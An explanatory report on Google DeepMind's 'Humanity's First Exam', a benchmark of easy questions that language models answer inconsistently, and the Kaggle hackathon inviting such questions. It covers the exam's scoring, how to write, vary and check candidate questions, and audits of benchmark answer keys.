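# The Kaggle Hackathon for Humanity's First Exam: Finding Easy Questions That Language Models Get Wrong

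## What Google launched and why it tests easy questions

Humanity's First Exam (HFE) is a benchmark for large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with known answers that researchers use to compare systems. Most well-known benchmarks are hard, but HFE consists of 544 questions that people generally find easy, and a model does well only if it consistently gets them right. Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, released it on 24 November 2026. Alongside it, the company opened a hackathon, a public contest for new questions that language models still get wrong.

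Kelly (2026) announced the exam and the hackathon in a post on Google's blog, *Humanity's First Exam*. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) describe how the exam works in more detail in a technical report with the same title and date. The report has nine authors, from Google DeepMind, Google Cloud and Google Research.

Google runs both the exam and the hackathon on Kaggle, a website for data-science contests that it bought in 2017. In an ordinary Kaggle contest, a host supplies data and a problem, and entrants build software that makes predictions. The site scores them against a hidden set of answers and ranks the entrants on a live leaderboard. Kaggle also hosts benchmarks such as HFE, with leaderboards that rank AI models instead of people.

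In the spring of 2026, Google DeepMind ran a Kaggle hackathon in which entrants designed tests for AI. Google's *Measuring progress toward AGI* invited people to design tests of five mental abilities, including attention and social cognition, for which the company thought existing tests fell furthest short. Entrants could build their tests on Kaggle's Community Benchmarks service and try them on a range of leading models. In *Designing Games for LLMs (and winning a DeepMind hackathon)*, the blogger zxsimon describes entering two complete benchmarks with a partner and winning a prize for the one on executive functions, the abilities behind planning and self-control.

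Rojas (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* that entrants in the new hackathon submit everyday questions that current models get wrong. The prizes total $50,000, and the deadline is 15 December.

Google wrote the exam, owns the site that hosts it and makes some of the models on its leaderboard. This is a conflict of interest in principle, but the launch results show little sign of favouritism. Faisal (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra came first, about 12 percentage points ahead of Google's flagship, Gemini 4 Carbon.

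### Why easy questions

By the autumn of 2026, language models were solving problems that had defeated specialists. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved the last remaining problem in the top tier of FrontierMath, a benchmark of research-level mathematics, according to the Chinese-language report *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (henry, 2026). Kelly and colleagues add a gold-medal performance at the world finals of the main university programming contest. They also cite a Lean 4 formalisation of the generalised Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, which the mathematician Levent Alpöge reported in 2026. Lean 4 is a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. Yet models this capable still sometimes miscount the objects in a picture or get a short sequence of colours wrong.

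Rojas notes that Kaggle's announcement of the exam called this unevenness "jagged intelligence", meaning that a model can beat people in one field and fail a task that a child could do in another. Kelly and colleagues prefer "jagged frontier", a term they trace to Dell'Acqua and colleagues in 2023 and the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy in 2024. The frontier is the boundary of what a model can do, and it is jagged because it includes some very technical tasks but leaves out some trivial ones.

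The pattern surprises people because a person who can do a hard task can usually do easier ones too. Anyone who can prove a theorem about prime numbers can also count coffee mugs, so an employer who has checked the first skill has no reason to check the second. A language model that can prove the theorem may still miscount the mugs, so the only way to find out whether it can count them is to test it, preferably several times.

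Researchers have mostly not built benchmarks from easy questions that models get wrong. When models reach high scores on a test, it no longer distinguishes between them, so researchers write a harder one. The name of Google's exam plays on the best-known of these harder tests, *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), a set of expert-level questions meant to be the final academic benchmark of its kind. The Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the HLE Contributors Consortium (2026) later published it in *Nature* as *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*. A "first" exam instead covers what people learn early and seldom get wrong.

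Benchmarks also commonly give a model one try at each question, or give it several and count the question as solved if any try succeeds. Both methods measure what Kelly and colleagues call the capability ceiling, the most a model can do. They wanted to measure the "reliability floor", the level a model reaches every time. The two can differ greatly. For example, a model that answers a question correctly 75% of the time will almost certainly succeed at least once in four independent tries, but it will get all four right only about a third of the time.

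The low floor matters in practice because if a model does a task well one day and badly the next, users cannot tell where it is worth using, and nobody can safely leave it to run a process unattended. Rojas points out that small error rates compound in work with many steps. At 97% accuracy per step, with independent errors and no chance to correct them, a chain of 23 steps fails more often than it succeeds. These assumptions favor the argument, since software agents can often check their work and try again. The exam does not test such chains because Kelly and colleagues restricted it to single questions with single answers, so that the scores would reflect the model and not the tools around it.

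They also make a bolder claim, that failures on elementary tasks are "a byproduct of modern evaluation design". This is somewhat plausible, since companies work hard to raise the scores that people watch, and few people have been watching whether models can count mugs four times in a row. But the researchers set out to find how low the floor is, how wide the gap is between ceiling and floor, and where the failures cluster. Their findings can show that ordinary scores hide the failures, but not that ordinary scores cause them. A model might well misread pictures for reasons unrelated to how it is tested.

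Some researchers had already tested models by repeating the same question, and others had reworded questions to see whether the answers changed. Kelly and colleagues knew of no benchmark that did both on elementary tasks with text and pictures, and that combination is their main claim to novelty. Their scoring built on a measure from Yao and colleagues (2024), who had studied consistency over repeated attempts.

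### What the exam contains

A prompt is a written question given to the model, sometimes with a picture. A run is one answer by a model to one prompt (the technical report uses the word "rollout"). Runs of the same prompt can differ because language models normally choose their words partly at random. Kelly and colleagues use "reliability" to mean that a model consistently produces correct answers.

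The researchers grouped the questions into families of four, each made up of an original question, called the seed prompt, and three variants of it. Faisal explains that the variants change the seed's wording, objects or layout but keep its underlying logic. A model gets credit for a family in the exam's main score only if it answers all four prompts correctly in four runs each, or 16 correct answers out of 16. It therefore loses credit if it answers the same question inconsistently, or if it always solves one version of a problem but sometimes fails a close variant. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of prompts correctly on a single run, but on average they earned credit for only 85.8% of families.

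Kelly and colleagues print two of the prompts as examples. The first pairs a picture of coffee mugs with the question "How many coffee mugs in the forefront do not have steam rising from them?" The answer is 4. They label the skill object counting, but a model also has to decide which mugs are at the front and which of those have no steam above them. A model that overlooks the word "not" will count the mugs with steam instead.

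In the second example, the picture shows a neon sign, and the task is to list the colour of the third letter of each word in order, separated by semicolons. The correct answer is "green; yellow; white; blue; blue". The question is categorised as colour identification, but like the first example it also tests other skills, since a model must separate the words, find the third letter in each and keep its place from one word to the next. A mistake in any of the five colours makes the whole answer wrong. Models from more than one company failed each of the two prompts, although neither requires knowledge beyond reading and counting.

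The exam has 136 families, for a total of 544 prompts. According to Rojas, 316 prompts in 79 families include pictures, and the other 228, in 57 families, are text only. About 58% of the exam therefore tests a model's sight as well as its reasoning, so the total score depends a good deal on how well a model sees. For someone who uses a model only for text, the separate text results are more relevant.

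The families are spread unevenly across 20 skills. Thirteen test constraint satisfaction, which means following strict instructions, often about what to leave out, that go against what the model would naturally write. Eight test algorithmic and symbolic execution, which means manipulating symbols by rule without regard to their meaning. Four test commonsense and physical reasoning, three test simple arithmetic, and only two test reasoning about causes and hypothetical cases. Those two families contain eight prompts in total, too few to conclude much about that skill by itself.

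Kelly and colleagues began the list of skills by collecting widely shared posts from X and Reddit in which people showed off elementary mistakes by newly released models. They sorted these mistakes into five broad areas, such as visual perception and questions with a false premise, and left out image generation because it is harder to mark objectively. A trial set of 500 prompts, which also drew on public lists of failures and elementary reasoning exams, showed that the broad areas mixed several skills in one question, so the researchers split them into 23 narrower skills. The finished exam has questions on 20 of these, and analogical reasoning is one of the three without any.

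The researchers wrote new questions for the exam because models might have been trained on the ones from social media. They kept a seed prompt only if people could solve it without expertise, a failure on it would look absurd, and at least one of five then-current models got it wrong at least once in four runs. Because of that last condition, the questions are far from a random sample of easy ones. A model that fails 3% of runs on this exam presumably fails a smaller share of the simple questions people ask it in daily life.

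The model answers without searching the web or running code, Faisal reports. Google has published 112 of the prompts under a licence that lets anyone reuse them with credit, and people planning to enter the hackathon can study them. It keeps the other 432 private so that no company can train its models on the answers.

Secrecy protects the questions from leaking, but they can still become too easy as models improve. Kelly and colleagues screened their seed prompts in May and June 2026 against models such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. By the launch in November, newer models had overtaken these. The best of them, GPT-6.2 Astra, earned credit for 92.4% of the 136 families, missing only about ten. Rojas writes that Google is asking the public for new questions to keep the exam up to date and expects the winning ones to shape later versions.

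## What the hackathon asks for, its rules, dates and prizes

The hackathon asks the public for everyday questions that today's language models still get wrong. "Everyday" probably means that a question needs only everyday knowledge, not that people often ask it. Rojas reports that Google also calls the exam's own questions everyday, and one of them is about the colour of the third letter of each word on a neon sign, which few people have ever needed to know. A question that people do ask is the safer choice because it fits both meanings.

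It is less clear which models count as "today's models". The weakest of the 18 models that Google tested for the launch earned credit for only 18.6% of the exam's families, far below the leader, GPT-6.2 Astra. An entrant could probably find a question that the weakest model gets wrong fairly quickly, but might search for days for one that Astra gets wrong. Rojas writes of tasks that trip up "frontier models" (the most capable ones), while Faisal writes only of "current models". A question that several of the strongest models get wrong would fit both descriptions.

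### Dates and rules

The hackathon opened with the exam on 24 November 2026 and runs for three weeks, through 15 December. Kaggle contests usually close at 11:59 p.m. UTC. If this one does too, the deadline in New York is 6:59 p.m. that day.

Rojas and Faisal report the task, the closing date and the total prize, but few other rules. They do not say who may enter, how large a team may be, or how many questions each entrant may submit and in what form. They also do not say whether an entry needs a picture or variants, how an entrant must show that a model fails, or whether AI may write the questions. They omit the judges' names, the judging criteria, the licence on entries, the split of the prizes and the date Google will announce the winners. Entrants should check the rules on Kaggle's page for the hackathon for these details before they do much work.

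Kelly and colleagues explain how they chose the exam's questions, but this is a poor guide to the hackathon's missing rules because Google may want something different from the public. For example, the researchers needed three variants of each seed prompt to calculate their main score. Google could ask entrants for variants too, or it could accept single questions and have its staff write the variants.

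Some of these rules are worth checking first because a mistake would be hard to fix on the last day. If an entry must include variants, the entrant has to write and check four prompts instead of one. If it includes a picture, the entrant may need permission to use it, and taking a new photograph is often easier than finding the owner of an old one. A question already posted on social media may no longer be eligible.

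The judging criteria could also change which question is worth submitting. Judges who want a striking example might prefer a funny question that one model gets wrong to a dull one that ten models get wrong, while scoring by the number of failures would favour the dull one.

### Prizes

Rojas reports that the $50,000 in prizes consists of "Kaggle swag rather than cash", meaning branded merchandise such as shirts and mugs. Faisal gives the same total but doesn't say what form the prizes take. Rojas's article misstates the top five models' average score as 85.6% instead of 85.8%, but a writer is less likely to add "rather than cash" by accident than to get a decimal wrong. The prizes are therefore probably merchandise, unless Kaggle states otherwise in its rules.

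The total would cover 500 merchandise prizes worth an average of $100 each, so Google may be planning many small prizes instead of a few large ones. That would improve an ordinary entrant's chance of winning something, though the prize might be a small item such as a hoodie.

Merchandise does not compensate entrants for their time or for the cost of running a question many times on commercial models. The hackathon therefore suits someone who has already noticed a model making a silly mistake and can spend an evening testing it, more than a team that would need to recover its costs. It may also attract fewer people who submit questions in bulk in the hope of a payout. By contrast, Scale AI's *Submit Your Toughest Questions for Humanity's Last Exam* (2024) advertised a $500,000 prize pool and invited successful contributors to be co-authors of the paper.

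Rojas also expects winning questions to help shape later versions of the exam if they expose new blind spots, meaning weaknesses that the exam does not already cover, but this is not guaranteed. "Help shape" could mean that Google adds the question as it stands, rewrites it, or only takes it as a hint about which skill to test next, so winners may not see their own questions in the exam.

### The position on 6 December

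As of 6 December, the hackathon is still open, with nine days left, and has no winners yet. Press coverage doesn't give the number of entrants or entries. The most recent article, *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* (Rojas, 2026), was published on 4 December and covers the models' scores, not the hackathon.

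## Choosing and writing a question

An entrant who doesn't yet have a model failure in mind can follow the procedure that Kelly and colleagues used to write the exam's own questions. It is the best guide available because it shows in some detail which easy questions Google thought worth asking, though it is not the hackathon's rulebook.

### Google's procedure

The researchers started from the mistakes people had shared on social media. They labelled each prompt in their trial set with the abilities it required and grouped similar ones, which gave them the 23 skills. They then wrote new seed prompts for each skill.

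This produced 321 seeds, or about 14 per skill. The finished exam has only 136 families, so more than half of the seeds did not reach it, including all of the seeds for three skills. Some were presumably dropped when people tried to answer them. Since Google's researchers lost that many, an entrant should probably write five or six candidates before polishing one.

The same steps work on a small scale. Recent posts are the best place to start, since newer models may no longer make the mistakes shown in older posts. The useful part of a post is the skill the model failed at. For example, if a post shows a model misreading a station clock, the skill is reading a pointer on a dial, and a new question could use a kitchen scale or a car's fuel gauge. Copying the clock question would be riskier, since newer models may have learned the answer from the replies under the post.

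### What Google required of a seed

Each seed had to test a single skill, so that a wrong answer would show what had gone wrong. Suppose a question shows a shop receipt and asks how much change the customer should get from £20. A model that answers wrongly may have misread a price or subtracted badly, and it is often impossible to tell which from the answer alone.

Google did not apply this rule very strictly. For instance, its question about coffee mugs tests more than counting. A practical reading of the rule is that one skill should make the question difficult for models, and they should almost never get any other step wrong.

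Each seed also had to get at least one wrong answer from a panel of five models, each run four times. The panel consisted of Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5.

The requirement of one wrong answer in 20 is easy to meet. If each of the five models answered a question correctly 95% of the time, the question would still have about a 64% chance of passing. A question could also pass if only Flash-Lite, a small model that Google built for speed and low cost, got it wrong.

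The panel dates from May and June 2026, so an entrant needs a newer one. A reasonable panel would be GPT-6.2 Astra, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's leading model. Faisal reports that Fable earned credit for 73.7% of the exam's families, well below Astra's score, so Fable is more likely than Astra to get a question wrong. An entrant should also look for more than one wrong answer in 20, since a single mistake may not happen again.

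Finally, each seed had to pass three yes-or-no tags: Simplicity, Relatability and Shock Value. Kelly and colleagues call these "virality criteria", presumably because they describe the kind of mistake people share online.

A seed has Simplicity if someone can easily explain both the task and the mistake. A seating puzzle with six guests and eight rules would fail, even if anyone could solve it with patience, because readers would have to work through it to see that the model was wrong.

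The relatability tag requires that people can easily solve the question with common sense or their own eyes. Questions that involve reading an X-ray or scoring a hand of bridge don't qualify. The requirement ensures that nobody can blame a wrong answer on the model's lack of specialist knowledge.

For Shock Value, a failure must look absurd in a model that can do much harder things. Miscounting five sweets on a plate would qualify, but misjudging the number in a full jar would not, since people usually get that wrong too.

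The tags overlap, and the last one is partly a matter of taste. They also favour embarrassing mistakes over harmful ones. Misreading the total on an invoice could do a user more harm than miscounting mugs, but the miscount makes a funnier post. If the hackathon's judges share this preference, an entrant who has found both failures would probably do better to submit the one that a stranger would understand at a glance.

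### Where models fail most often

Questions about pictures are the most promising. Rojas reports that errors of visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers on the exam. Models misjudged a position, direction or path in 31% of wrong answers, miscounted objects in 23%, and made other visual mistakes in 19%.

This is partly because more than half of the prompts include a picture. Even so, a prompt with a picture produced about twice as many wrong answers as a prompt without one. The shares may be different for the strongest models, since weaker models presumably made most of the mistakes.

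Questions about position, direction and path are easy to find around the house. An entrant could photograph a tangle of cables and ask which plug belongs to the white one, or photograph several shoes and ask how many point towards the door. Counting questions are even easier to write, and easy to mark. Objects that touch or partly overlap are worth trying, as long as each one stays visible.

Pictures also have an advantage when models reason for longer. Many models can work through a question in writing before answering, and users can often choose how much reasoning the model does. Kelly and colleagues found that extra reasoning helped far less with visual perception than with text and symbolic tasks. A model that gets a text question wrong on a quick setting may therefore get it right when a judge chooses a slower one.

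A likely explanation is that the model reasons from what it has perceived in the picture. If it has registered 11 spoons where there are 13, careful reasoning will not find the other two. *Seeing Is Solving*, a study of how models handle visual maths problems, cites a supporting analysis by Sun and colleagues (2026). Their analysis suggests that many apparent failures of reasoning about diagrams begin as failures of perception, after which models rely on clues in the text.

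Artificial Analysis' *VIALS-AA* (2026) provides weaker evidence. It tests models on 161 tasks about scientific images and lets them use tools to inspect the images and run code. Claude Sonnet 5.5 used its tools 3.6 times as often per task as GPT-6.1 Sol, but they scored almost the same, at 60% and 59%. Because these are different models, the comparison cannot show how either would have scored with more or less inspection.

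Text questions are still worth considering because they need no photograph and usually cost less to run. Following strict instructions and manipulating symbols are the obvious skills to try, since over a third of the exam's text families test one or the other. An entrant who tries either should test the question on the slowest reasoning setting available before spending more time on it.

### Making three variants

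Variants of a question are useful even if the hackathon doesn't ask for them. If a model miscounts the spoons in one photograph, the cause might be an odd reflection. If it also fails three similar questions, it more likely has trouble with counting.

An entrant can change a question's wording, objects or layout but keep its logic, as in the exam. For a picture question, that means rephrasing the question, photographing different things or rearranging the same ones. For a text question, changing the layout could mean reordering the facts or setting out a list differently.

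Difficulty should stay the same too, and keeping the logic does not guarantee this. Suppose a question asks for a sentence about the sea without the letter "e". Replacing "e" with "z" keeps the logic but makes the task trivial, because most sentences contain no "z". Replacing it with "a", another common letter, would keep the difficulty much closer to the original.

In GSM-Symbolic (2024), an influential early study of such changes, Mirzadeh and colleagues turned school maths problems into templates and filled them with new names and numbers. They reported that the scores of 25 models fell, and concluded that the models lacked genuine reasoning. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez disputed this in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (2026). They retested 20 models, using a statistical method that allows for differences between individual questions, and found significant changes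 in only half of them. If a model does slightly worse on a few variants of an entrant's question, the difference may therefore be due to chance.

Rewording a question can change a model's answer even when it hardly changes the model's average score. *Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on reworded factual and mathematical questions, with random sampling turned off. Average scores usually changed by five percentage points or less, because changes from right to wrong were largely offset by changes from wrong to right. But for up to 23% of questions, a model's result on the original wording differed from its most common result across all the versions.

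GPT-4.1 solved 94% of a set of school maths problems in their original wording, but for about 15% of the problems, its results conflicted between different wordings. This is a good reason to judge a model on a whole family of wordings, since testing any single one would have hidden much of the inconsistency.

Some changes to a question lower models' scores much more than others. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) altered the questions in six multiple-choice tests without changing the answers. The most harmful change to individual words, such as adding typos or odd spacing, lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score by an average of 6.5 points, while the most harmful paraphrase lowered it by only 0.4. GPT-5, on its minimal reasoning setting, lost 9.3 and 5.7 points respectively. Putting stray characters such as quotation marks around the question caused the largest average loss, about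 21 points, in a small model, Llama 3.1 8B.

Typos can easily make a model fail, but they make poor variants because a misspelt question about spoons tests whether the model can cope with typos as well as whether it can count. Reasoning before answering did not help much. For the most damaging changes to words, it reduced Claude's average loss only from 2.8 to 2.4 points.

Entrants should probably write their rewordings by hand. Romanou and colleagues had GPT-4o write the paraphrases, which they suggest may have made the questions easier by standardising the language. They also ran each version only once, so some of the measured differences may be random.

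Replacing a name with a description is another change to avoid. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (Reddy M and Karmakar, 2026) tested this on six older models with 100 multiple-choice questions. Average accuracy fell by 7.0 points, compared with 5.1 for ordinary paraphrases. The sample is small, and GPT-4o did almost nine points better on the paraphrases, so the exact figures mean little. But a description clearly adds a step, since someone asked to count "the utensils used for eating soup" must first work out that these are spoons.

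The authors attribute the drop largely to memorization, since the original questions had been public for years and models may have learned their wording. A newly written seed mostly avoids this problem.

Most of the models tested in these four 2026 studies are now old, so the studies are a better guide to which changes to avoid than to how much a current model's score will move. All four used text questions, so they provide little evidence about pictures.

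To check their rewordings, Faghih and colleagues discarded versions that shared too many words with the original, then used two automated checks to confirm that the meaning had not changed. People who compared about 1,250 pairs agreed in 92% to 98% of cases that both versions asked exactly the same thing. An entrant with only three variants can show a friend each one beside the original and ask whether both ask exactly the same thing.

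### An invented example

The following invented family of questions shows the steps from first idea to finished question. Nobody has tested it on a model, and current models may well answer every question correctly.

The entrant has read that models miscount objects, and photographs nine spoons and seven forks on a kitchen table. The first version of the question is "If each guest needs one spoon and one fork, how many guests can eat?" The answer is 7. The question qualifies for all three tags because it is easy to explain, anyone can solve it, and a wrong answer would look silly.

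The question about forks and spoons fails the requirement to test a single skill, because a model has to tell forks from spoons, count both and choose the smaller number. A model that answers 8 may have counted one fork too many or mistaken a spoon for a fork. A correct answer is not much more informative, since a model that counted ten spoons instead of nine would still answer 7.

To fix the question, the entrant removes the forks and asks only, "How many spoons are on the table?" Nine spoons in a neat row would probably be too easy for current models, so the new photograph shows 13 spoons scattered across the table, with three pairs crossing and both ends of every spoon visible. Thirteen is a good number because cutlery often comes in sets of six, eight or twelve, so a model that guesses a usual set size will be wrong.

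The entrant should now run the seed on several current models, before doing any work on variants. If at least one of them fails, the next step is to complete the family:

| Prompt | Picture | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed | 13 scattered spoons, three pairs crossing | How many spoons are on the table? | 13 |
| New wording | The same photograph | Count the spoons on the table and give the total. | 13 |
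| New objects | 13 forks in the same positions | How many forks are on the table? | 13 |
| New layout | 14 spoons in new positions, three pairs crossing | How many spoons are on the table? | 14 |

Forks are a good substitute for spoons because they are about as long and also have one broad end, so they are about as easy to count. Coins would be a worse choice because they are a different shape and cannot cross in the same way.

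The last variant has 14 spoons so that a model cannot pass the whole family by answering 13 every time. The number therefore changes along with the layout, but one more spoon should make little difference to the difficulty. Lining the spoons up in a row would affect it more, because it would remove the crossings. Asking how many spoons do not touch another would test a second skill and recreate the problem with the guests.

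If no model fails the seed, the entrant can take another photograph with a few more spoons or crossings. This works only while people can still count the spoons easily. Once a friend needs a second attempt to count them, the entrant should move on to the next candidate.

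## Checking that the answer is right and that people can find it

When a model's answer differs from the answer key, either the model or the key may be wrong. The question might also have two reasonable answers, or the picture might be too blurred for anyone to read. Entrants should rule out problems with the key, the question and the picture before drawing any conclusion about a model, because searching for questions that models fail also turns up faulty ones.

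Suppose entrants write 1,000 easy questions and put the wrong answer in the key for 50 of them. A model that answers 96% of the other 950 correctly will miss 38. It will also be marked wrong on nearly all of the 50, because a correct answer won't match the key. More than half of its roughly 88 apparent failures would then be the writers' mistakes, although only 5% of the questions were faulty.

Questions that every model fails deserve the most suspicion. *What Makes a Terminal-Bench Task Hard?* (2026) examined such tasks in Terminal-Bench, a benchmark in which models work through a computer's command line. It concluded that a failure by every model is useful evidence only once someone knows the cause. Some of the tasks were real challenges worth keeping, but others needed to be fixed or removed.

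### The audits of Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam shows how much harm bad answer keys can do. The organisers kept a question only if leading models failed it, then put it through two rounds of review. Reviewers spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to fully check its accuracy, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*.

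In 2025 FutureHouse, which builds AI agents that search scientific literature, audited the text-only chemistry and biology questions using expert review and AI analysis. It found published research that directly contradicted the answers to about 29% (±3.7 percentage points) of them. FutureHouse blamed the incentives used to build the benchmark.

Scale AI had already run a "bug bounty", which ended on 21 March 2025, asking the public to report significant errors. After the audit, the organisers did their own check and revised their paper, reporting that experts disputed 18% of answers in a subset of questions on health and related sciences. They added that this would rise to 25% if one dissenting expert were enough to count a question as disputed. Much of the difference between the two audits may therefore come from how many experts had to object.

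For *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) reviewed all 2,500 questions. Outside experts judged each question, its answer and its worked solution, and several AI models attempted it eight times. Experts at Alibaba, the Chinese technology company where the researchers work, made the final decision. They approved 668 questions unchanged, corrected 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. Some of the 1,143 already had the right answer and needed changes only to the worked solution, which doesn't affect a model's score.

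One of the wrong keys was for a question about a technique in which a small language model drafts text and a larger one accepts or rejects each piece. The question was how often a model doing both jobs would accept its own draft. The original answer was less than 100%, because computer chips can introduce tiny rounding differences. Zhai and colleagues changed it to exactly 100%, which is correct in theory. An engineer could still defend the original answer, so the question probably needed the words "in theory" as well as a new key.

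The corrections raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 14% to 52% on text-only questions where the wording or the answer had changed, and from 33% to 43% on the whole text-only set. About ten points of the model's apparent weakness therefore came from errors in the test. Some of this gain may be artificial, because the researchers used models' answers to help find errors, which could have pulled some answer keys towards the answers that models tend to give. Experts made the final decisions, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

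Humanity's First Exam should have far fewer errors in its answer key, because anyone can check a count of coffee mugs in seconds. Kelly and colleagues found that the five best models all scored 100% on the exam's question families when one success in four tries was enough. Five models would be unlikely to keep giving the same wrong answers, so the answers in the key are probably almost all right.

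Ambiguous questions are harder to rule out this way. If a model reads an unclear question one way in three runs and another way in the fourth, it will look unreliable even though both readings are reasonable. Testing the questions on people is the best way to find the ambiguous ones.

### How people did on the exam's questions

Google tested the seed prompts on people. Faisal reports that at least three of four independent raters correctly answered each prompt in the final set. The raters' accuracy on a single attempt averaged 90.8%.

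If that average covers the 136 final seeds, with four raters each, then all four raters were right on 86 seeds and one was wrong on the other 50, which is more than a third of these easy questions.

The best models scored 96% to 98% on single runs, higher than the raters. The comparison is rough because the models' figure also includes the variants, which may be slightly easier or harder than the seeds. But it does make clear that "easy for people" here means only that "a majority of humans can complete" the tasks, as Kelly and colleagues put it. This is a much weaker condition than everyone always getting them right.

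The three-out-of-four rule is also fairly lenient. A question that only 70% of people can answer has about a 65% chance of passing it. Some seeds probably passed by luck, so a new group of raters would likely score a little below 90.8% on the same questions.

Faisal doesn't say who the raters were, what instructions they had or whether they also answered the variants. These details matter because some people answer more carefully than others. Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, point out that AI researchers often compare models with whoever is easy to recruit, such as graduate students, collaborators or online workers. A colleague who enjoys puzzles may count the mugs twice, while an online worker paid by the question may only glance at the picture.

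Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, argues that a comparison with humans should define who took part, match the tools and time available, and keep the results of repeated attempts. Repeated attempts matter most for an exam about reliability. The 90.8% comes from single attempts, so it cannot show whether a person who answers correctly once would do so again.

This leaves a wide range of possible human scores on the exam's main measure. If each answer independently had a 9.2% chance of being wrong, a person would get all 16 right in only about 21% of families. If instead each person always got the same families right and the same ones wrong, the figure would be about 91%. The true figure is presumably somewhere in between, but finding it would require testing the same people repeatedly. The exam therefore does not show whether people are more or less reliable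 than models.

The case for a human advantage is much stronger when the gap in accuracy is large. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) gave 85 visual puzzles to three people and six models. The people scored between 94.1% and 97.6%, while the best model, GPT-5.5, scored 10.6%. All three people solved all five puzzles about counting tangled loops, and no model solved any. Three people are a tiny sample, but no plausible choice of volunteers would close a gap of more than 80 points. An entrant who finds a question with a gap this large can worry less about exactly how many people can answer it. Newer models may do better on these puzzles.

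### Faults to look for

Many faulty questions have two defensible answers. The answer to the old riddle "How many months have 28 days?" is 12, since every month has at least 28. A model that answers "one" has read the question as most people would in conversation. Adding "at least" removes the ambiguity, but it also removes the trick, and the question may then be too easy to submit. If the model answers the clearer version correctly, it probably had the skill all along.

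Unclear references are a related problem. The exam's own question about mugs "in the forefront" may be unclear, because a mug halfway back could reasonably be counted or left out. If the mugs stand in rows, "in the front row" would be clearer. If they don't, the entrant can take a new photograph with a wide gap between the near mugs and the far ones.

Entrants can easily miss that a picture's resolution is too low, because they have usually seen the real objects. Some AI services also shrink large pictures before the model processes them. If a photograph 4,000 pixels wide is shrunk to 1,000, a price tag 60 pixels across shrinks to 15, too few to read. An entrant can test for this by shrinking a copy of the picture and asking a friend to answer the question from it.

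Roughly one man in 12 of European descent has trouble telling some reds from greens, so a question that depends on this difference is not easy for everyone. A question that uses blue and yellow instead is safer.

On other questions, a correct answer can be marked wrong because of its format. The neon-sign question asks for colours separated by semicolons. A model that writes "green, yellow, white, blue, blue" has identified every colour correctly, but it would fail if the grader required an exact match. That would be fair in a test of following instructions, but this question is meant to test colour identification. Asking for a single number or word avoids most of these problems, though the answer key should still list equivalent answers, such as "13" and "thirteen".

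Even with a good answer key, an automatic grader can make mistakes. Suppose a model writes, "I first counted 14 spoons, but one is a reflection, so the answer is 13." A simple program that takes the first number in the reply will mark this correct answer wrong. Using another language model as the grader would probably solve this problem, but Costa cites evidence that the same answers can receive different scores when a different model judges them.

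Studies of grading give some idea of how common disagreements are. *AltRA-Test* (2026) tested 45 combinations of language models and prompting methods on 300 items with known labels. Human annotators were right 94% of the time on average, and 36 of the 45 combinations were less accurate. Comparing a number with an answer key should be easier than most labelling, so graders will probably make fewer errors on questions with numerical answers.

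Human graders don't always agree either. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), two of the authors used an answer key to mark the same 120 factual replies as correct, incorrect or declined, and they disagreed on nine. Graders would presumably disagree less often about short numerical answers.

Small grading errors matter more on this exam than on most because a model loses credit for a whole family if a single answer is rejected. If a grader wrongly rejected 1% of correct answers at random, a perfect model would earn credit for only about 85% of families. GPT-6.2 Astra earned credit for 92.4%, so Google's grader must have a lower error rate than that on Astra's answers. Even if grading errors caused every family Astra lost, a random error rate of about 0.5% would explain the losses. An entrant working by hand can avoid the problem by reading every answer marked wrong, which takes only a few minutes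 for a dozen runs.

### Trying a question on people

The entrant should write the answer key before seeing the models' answers, so that a confident reply cannot influence it. For a photograph of spoons, the entrant should count the real spoons while picking them up from the table, then count them again in the picture. If the two totals differ, one spoon is probably hidden behind another, and the entrant should retake the photograph.

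The next step is to show the question to people who haven't seen the answer. They should see the exact picture and wording that the entrant plans to submit, and write down their answers separately. It's better not to tell them that AI models get the question wrong, because they may then look for a trick and take more care than usual.

Asking four people would match Google's test, but asking ten would be much more informative. If the entrant keeps a question only when at least nine of ten people get it right, a question that 70% of people can answer has about a 15% chance of passing, compared with 65% under Google's rule. The stricter rule would also reject about a quarter of the questions that 90% of people can answer. That loss is reasonable for an entrant with several candidates, but one with only a single good question may prefer to ask more people.

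People's wrong answers are often more useful than their score. If two people give the same wrong answer, they may have interpreted the question differently than intended, and asking how they reached it will usually show whether they did. If the wrong answers are all different, the picture is more likely to be hard to make out. When several models agree on an answer that isn't in the key, the entrant should recheck the key first, though models can also share a mistake.

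Each variant needs its own check because a small change can introduce a new fault. Rearranging the spoons might hide one of them, and replacing them with forks might include a serving fork that only some people would count. If the answer key is wrong for one of the four prompts, even a model that answers all four correctly will fail the family.

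## Testing whether a model's failure is repeatable

If the question and its answer key are sound, a wrong answer is the model's mistake, but it may be a rare one. A model that miscounts 13 spoons once might count them correctly in the next 50 runs, and a judge who tried the question would then see the model answer correctly. To find out how often the model fails, an entrant needs to run the question repeatedly and have a way to score the answers.

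### The exam's measures

All the exam's measures are based on p, the chance that a model answers a prompt correctly in a single run. The average of p over all prompts is pass@1, the accuracy that most benchmarks report.

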